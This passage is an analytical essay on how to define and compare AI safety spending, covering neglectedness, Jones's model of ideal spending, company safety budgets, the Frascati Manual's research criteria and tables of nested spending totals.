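Even when the definitions match, which ratio to quote depends on what the writer wants to show. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, separates three meanings of "neglected". People may mean that extra money would pay for promising work nobody is doing yet, that they care about a problem much more than society does, or that few people and dollars go to it now. Only the last is a spending total. Oesterheld thinks it matters only as a proxy for the first, and that it is difficult to use as one because returns diminish differently in different fields.

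Writers who cite AI safety spending usually want to support one of four claims, each of which requires a different total: that another dollar would do unusual good, that society undervalues the risk, that spending falls short of an ideal, or that AI companies neglect safety.

### The value of another dollar

A donor needs to know how much of the promising work other people are already doing, whatever their reasons. If a bank's security team has already solved a problem, a grant to solve it again achieves nothing. The total should therefore include all effective work, weighted by how much it helps, which is the effect test with fractional weights.

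*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* attempts this for universities. It starts from 84,000–103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and estimates what share of their work is relevant:

relevant share = (capability share × overlap with short-term safety + short-term safety share) × overlap of short-term with long-term safety

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the work is on capability and 10% is directly on short-term safety, that 5% of the capability work also helps short-term safety, and that a tenth of all this safety work helps with advanced AI. The relevant share is then 1.45%, or about 1,300 of 90,000 people. The post treats such work as 80% less effective than work aimed at advanced AI, which leaves the equivalent of about 260 people. With the post's own inputs, universities seem to contribute about as much as the explicit safety field.

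According to one reply, the explicit field does about 70% of all the useful work. That would make the effective total about 1.4 times the explicit one, while the post's estimate would make it about twice. With logarithmic returns, another dollar would then be worth 30% or 50% less, respectively, than if only explicit spending counted. Both estimates predate most of the growth in safety grants, so the correction may be smaller now.

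80,000 Hours allows either a direct count or a weighted count of all effort, so long as the solvability score uses the same count. Suppose that direct spending on a problem is $1 billion, that work done for other reasons contributes as much as another $3 billion would, and that an extra $1 billion would solve 1% of the problem. Under the direct count, doubling spending adds $1 billion and solves 1%. Under the weighted count, doubling adds $4 billion and solves about 3%, or 0.75% per billion, which is close to the direct result. But if an analyst mixes the counts, dividing the 3% by $1 billion makes extra money look three times as useful as it is, and dividing the 1% by $4 billion makes it look a quarter as useful.

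Donors also choose between projects more often than between whole fields. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* recommends counting the money that goes to a particular solution. This seems right for a donor considering better masks, who learns little from the $130 billion spent on outbreaks. But this method is easy to abuse, and 80,000 Hours warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look more pressing than a broad one, such as global health. A fair comparison would set masks against equally specific AI safety work, such as tests for deception.

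### How much society cares

The claim that society undervalues a risk is about motives, so the spending figure used to support it should include only money people spend because of that risk. A Pakistani family that buys solar panels because the grid keeps failing hasn't shown any concern about the climate. The purpose test excludes most spending of this kind. Where the data exist, the additional-funding rule is better because it also excludes whatever the buyer would have spent anyway.

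A small budget doesn't prove indifference, since the risk may be tiny or expensive to reduce. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, allows for both in a calculation about asteroids, where the definition is easy because deflecting asteroids has hardly any other use. Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an impact that would devastate the United States at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's work has halved it. Over ten years that lowers the risk by 12 in a million. Across 340 million Americans, it saves about 4,080 lives on average, for a generously estimated $3 billion:

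$3bn / (0.000012 × 340m) ≈ $0.75m per life

For the same ten-year horizon, Jones's paper on AI risk would suggest a value of $7.5 million, ten times as much. Yet in a 2023 survey, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. Chevalier suggests that people may mind extinction less than the sum of individual deaths, that they may struggle to judge small probabilities, and that each country may leave others to pay. Only the first explanation means that society places a low value on avoiding the risk. The other two could keep AI safety spending low even if society cared a great deal about avoiding it.

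### Falling short of an ideal

A claim that spending is below an ideal level needs the same scope as the model that sets the ideal. Jones's model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* is the main example. A typical American chooses how much to consume now and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. If s is the share of GDP spent on lowering the risk, the best choice satisfies

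s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones takes 0.01 as a plausible minimum. The risk is 1%. The value of life is $10 million, the figure that American agencies use, divided by average yearly consumption of about $56,000, which gives roughly 180. So

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The result depends only on the size of the risk multiplied by the effectiveness of spending. Jones's slides from July 2025 give the same 1.8% when the risk is ten times smaller and spending is ten times as effective.

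The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with diminishing returns. At the baseline settings, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different settings. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1%, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. These results all leave out the value of future generations.

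In the model, spending is anything people give up to lower the risk of extinction, and there is no list of what the money would buy. Jones's slides from August 2025 mention slowing down, safety research and a focus on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research. DT Next's *Future-proofing* suggests computer scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. A count of research grants is therefore too narrow to compare with the model's ideal spending. The model's 1% is also the risk with no mitigation, so an analyst who leaves commercial security out of current spending should use an estimate of the risk that remains with that security in place.

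Other models would require different measures of safety spending. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), developers reduce the danger by accumulating safety knowledge, which takes the same compute they use to advance the frontier. The measure for that model would be the total compute used for safety research over several years, excluding legal and diplomatic work.

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* relies on McAleese's count for 2024, but current spending is an open question in Jones's own slides. The table uses two of Jones's less demanding ideal spending levels, 1% of American GDP and the $100 billion described in the August slides as straightforward to justify.

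| Current spending on AI safety | Ideal of $310bn | Ideal of $100bn |
|---|---|---|
| $0.11bn, McAleese's grants for 2024 | 2,800 times | 900 times |
| $1.5bn, grants for 2026 | 210 times | 67 times |
| $5.1bn, with company filters and safety research | 61 times | 20 times |
| $60bn, broad count | 5 times | 1.7 times |

The $5.1 billion figure fits the model best, since the broad count includes cybersecurity products at full price. With that figure, the gap is less than two orders of magnitude, though a higher ideal spending level can still produce a gap of three. Eight percent of GDP, which the post gives as $1.5 trillion, is about $2.3 trillion, or 1,500 times the grants for 2026.

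Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't say who would spend the money, and suggests that each government could spend on behalf of its own citizens in proportion to its GDP. A worldwide ideal of 1% of GDP would be about $1.1 trillion, roughly 220 times the $5.1 billion in worldwide spending.

Jones's results may also be too high. In the introduction, Jones values the removal of a 1% risk at $100,000 per person, or 5–10% of income a year for 10–20 years. But the baseline result is to spend 15.8% a year for ten years, which removes only a third of the risk. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model includes the full effect of ten years of spending on the risk, but apparently only one year of the cost.

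If so, the simple calculation should give 0.18% of GDP a year instead of 1.8%. That is about $56 billion, 11 times the $5.1 billion and slightly less than the broad count. In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75% and save 850,000 American lives on average, worth $8.5 trillion, which is less than the amount spent. If the risk were 5%, the lower of the two median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the same spending would save lives worth $42.5 trillion. Jones's case for large budgets can therefore still hold after the correction, but only if the risk is larger or the spending more effective than the baseline assumes.

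Even if spending falls short of such an ideal, that also doesn't show that another dollar would do unusual good. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* noted that the best health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the value Jones places on a life. A government might be right to spend more on AI safety even if a donor could do more good elsewhere. Another commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year would do net harm, because people in the field already accuse one another of making the risk worse. Jones's model excludes that possibility because, in it, more spending always lowers the risk.

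### Whether companies neglect safety

To show that companies neglect safety, a writer has to measure their safety and capability costs by the same rule. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known call for more safety spending. According to Scimex's press release, *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, large technology companies and public funders should put at least a third of their budgets into assessing and reducing risks. Gan describes the target as a third of research and development budgets. For Anthropic, a third of research compute would be about $4 billion a year, and a third of all costs about $8 billion. Its estimated $780 million of safety compute is about a fifth of the first figure and less than a tenth of the second.

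Both sides of a comparison should also include the same kinds of cost. Gan cites an Epoch AI analysis finding that compute makes up most of AI companies' expenses, so comparing only safety salaries with a company's total spending makes safety look tiny. If Anthropic spent $200 million on safety salaries, they would be 0.8% of its costs, and adding safety compute would raise the share to 4%.

An analyst who counts mixed-purpose work as safety must subtract it from the capability total to avoid counting it twice. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research uses 64% of compute and non-capability research uses 4%, a ratio of 16. Reclassifying a tenth of the capability research as safety changes the shares to 57.6% and 10.4%, a ratio of 5.5. Without the subtraction, the ratio would be 6.2.

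### What the Frascati Manual can settle

Statisticians faced a similar problem with research spending and largely solved it. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* dates from a meeting of national experts in Frascati, Italy, in June 1963, and governments still use it to make their research statistics comparable. The seventh edition, *Frascati Manual 2015*, uses essentially the same definitions as earlier editions, which helps with comparisons over time.

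According to the OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*, research and development is creative and systematic work that adds to knowledge or finds new applications for it. An activity has to meet five criteria:

- It aims at something new.
- It is creative.
- Its outcome is uncertain.
- It is systematic.
- Other people could use or reproduce the results.

Designing a new test for deception in AI models would meet all five criteria, while running a finished filter on millions of requests would not. *Defining Experimental Development* (2019) adds a distinction that is useful for company accounts. Product development covers everything from the first idea to the sale, and only the stage that produces new knowledge counts as research and development. An experiment with a new training method would therefore count, but much of the engineering needed to serve the finished model to customers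 would not. An analyst can apply this rule to both safety and capability work.

The manual's five criteria don't separate safety research from other AI research. A better way to detect deception and a better way to train larger models both meet them. The manual also gives no method for weighting research that serves both purposes, or for judging whether the work will reduce any risk. A count limited to research leaves out filters, model security and political campaigns for AI, disease surveillance for pandemics, and wind farms for climate. This definition suits comparisons of research spending alone, where the pandemic figure would be the $4 billion or less that funders spent on research into emerging diseases in 2024.

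### Two objections

The definition matters little when comparing safety spending with spending on AI development, which is at least five times as large even under the broad safety count. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues for a much wider count but still concludes that the field is extremely small beside investment in AI capabilities. The definition matters more in the comparison with pandemic spending, where it decides which field gets more. It also matters in the comparison with Jones's ideal, because a fivefold gap and a 2,800-fold gap call for different policies. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, and the case for a new tax is much stronger if spending has to rise a hundredfold.

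The opposite complaint is that the ratios are too flexible to mean anything. *everything is neglected* gives the example of an appeal that contrasts the $9.2 trillion a year needed to stop climate change with the $15 billion spent. Advocates for nearly any cause could make such an appeal, and nearly all of them could point to another cause that gets more money. The post recommends comparing only the causes that a donor is choosing between.

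That is good advice for donors, and a fair criticism of anyone who tries several ratios and publishes the most striking one. But a writer who settles on a claim first has much less freedom to choose a ratio. TikTok's trust and safety budget is not evidence that AI developers neglect safety research, and the price of solar panels is weak evidence of how much people fear climate change. Comparing spending with an ideal level doesn't guarantee a shortfall either. In a third of Jones's simulations, the ideal level is zero, so any spending would be too much.

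### How to report the figures

An analyst who doesn't know which claim readers want to test can publish running totals, where each row adds to the one above, and state the weight given to each addition. Readers can then use the row that suits their argument or change a weight they disagree with. The table does this for AI safety in 2026, with strict, middle and generous choices, though several of the weights are guesses.

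| Nested total | Weight on the addition (strict, middle, generous) | Strict | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 1, 1, 1 | $1.2bn | $1.5bn | $1.9bn |
| Plus Anthropic's safety research compute | 1, 1, 1 | $1.9bn | $2.3bn | $2.6bn |
| Plus filters at Anthropic and OpenAI | 0, 1, 1 | $1.9bn | $5.1bn | $5.5bn |
| Plus the two companies' capability research | 0, 1/16, 1/8 | $1.9bn | $7.9bn | $11.1bn |
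| Plus AI cybersecurity products | 0, 0.01, 0.02 | $1.9bn | $8.4bn | $12.1bn |

Comparing AI safety spending with pandemic or climate spending requires a table for each, built by the same rules. The tables have to show what share of each partly relevant project they count, because climate aid donors who use the same Rio markers count anywhere from 30% to 100% of such a project.

Both tables should cover the same year, even if it is an older one. AI safety grants grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a two-year mismatch can distort the ratio more than most disputes over what to include. For now 2024 is the safest choice, because pandemic and climate totals for 2026 don't exist yet. Both tables should also use the same measure, either payments or commitments.

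A comparison of pandemic and AI safety spending should be equally strict with both fields. Greg Lewis weighted pandemic spending by its relevance to catastrophe and got $1–10 billion. The closest match in the AI table is the last row. Dividing Lewis's low figure by the strict AI total gives a ratio of 0.5, and dividing his high figure by the generous total gives 0.8. Being strict with one field and generous with the other gives ratios of 0.08 and 5.3, a 60-fold range.
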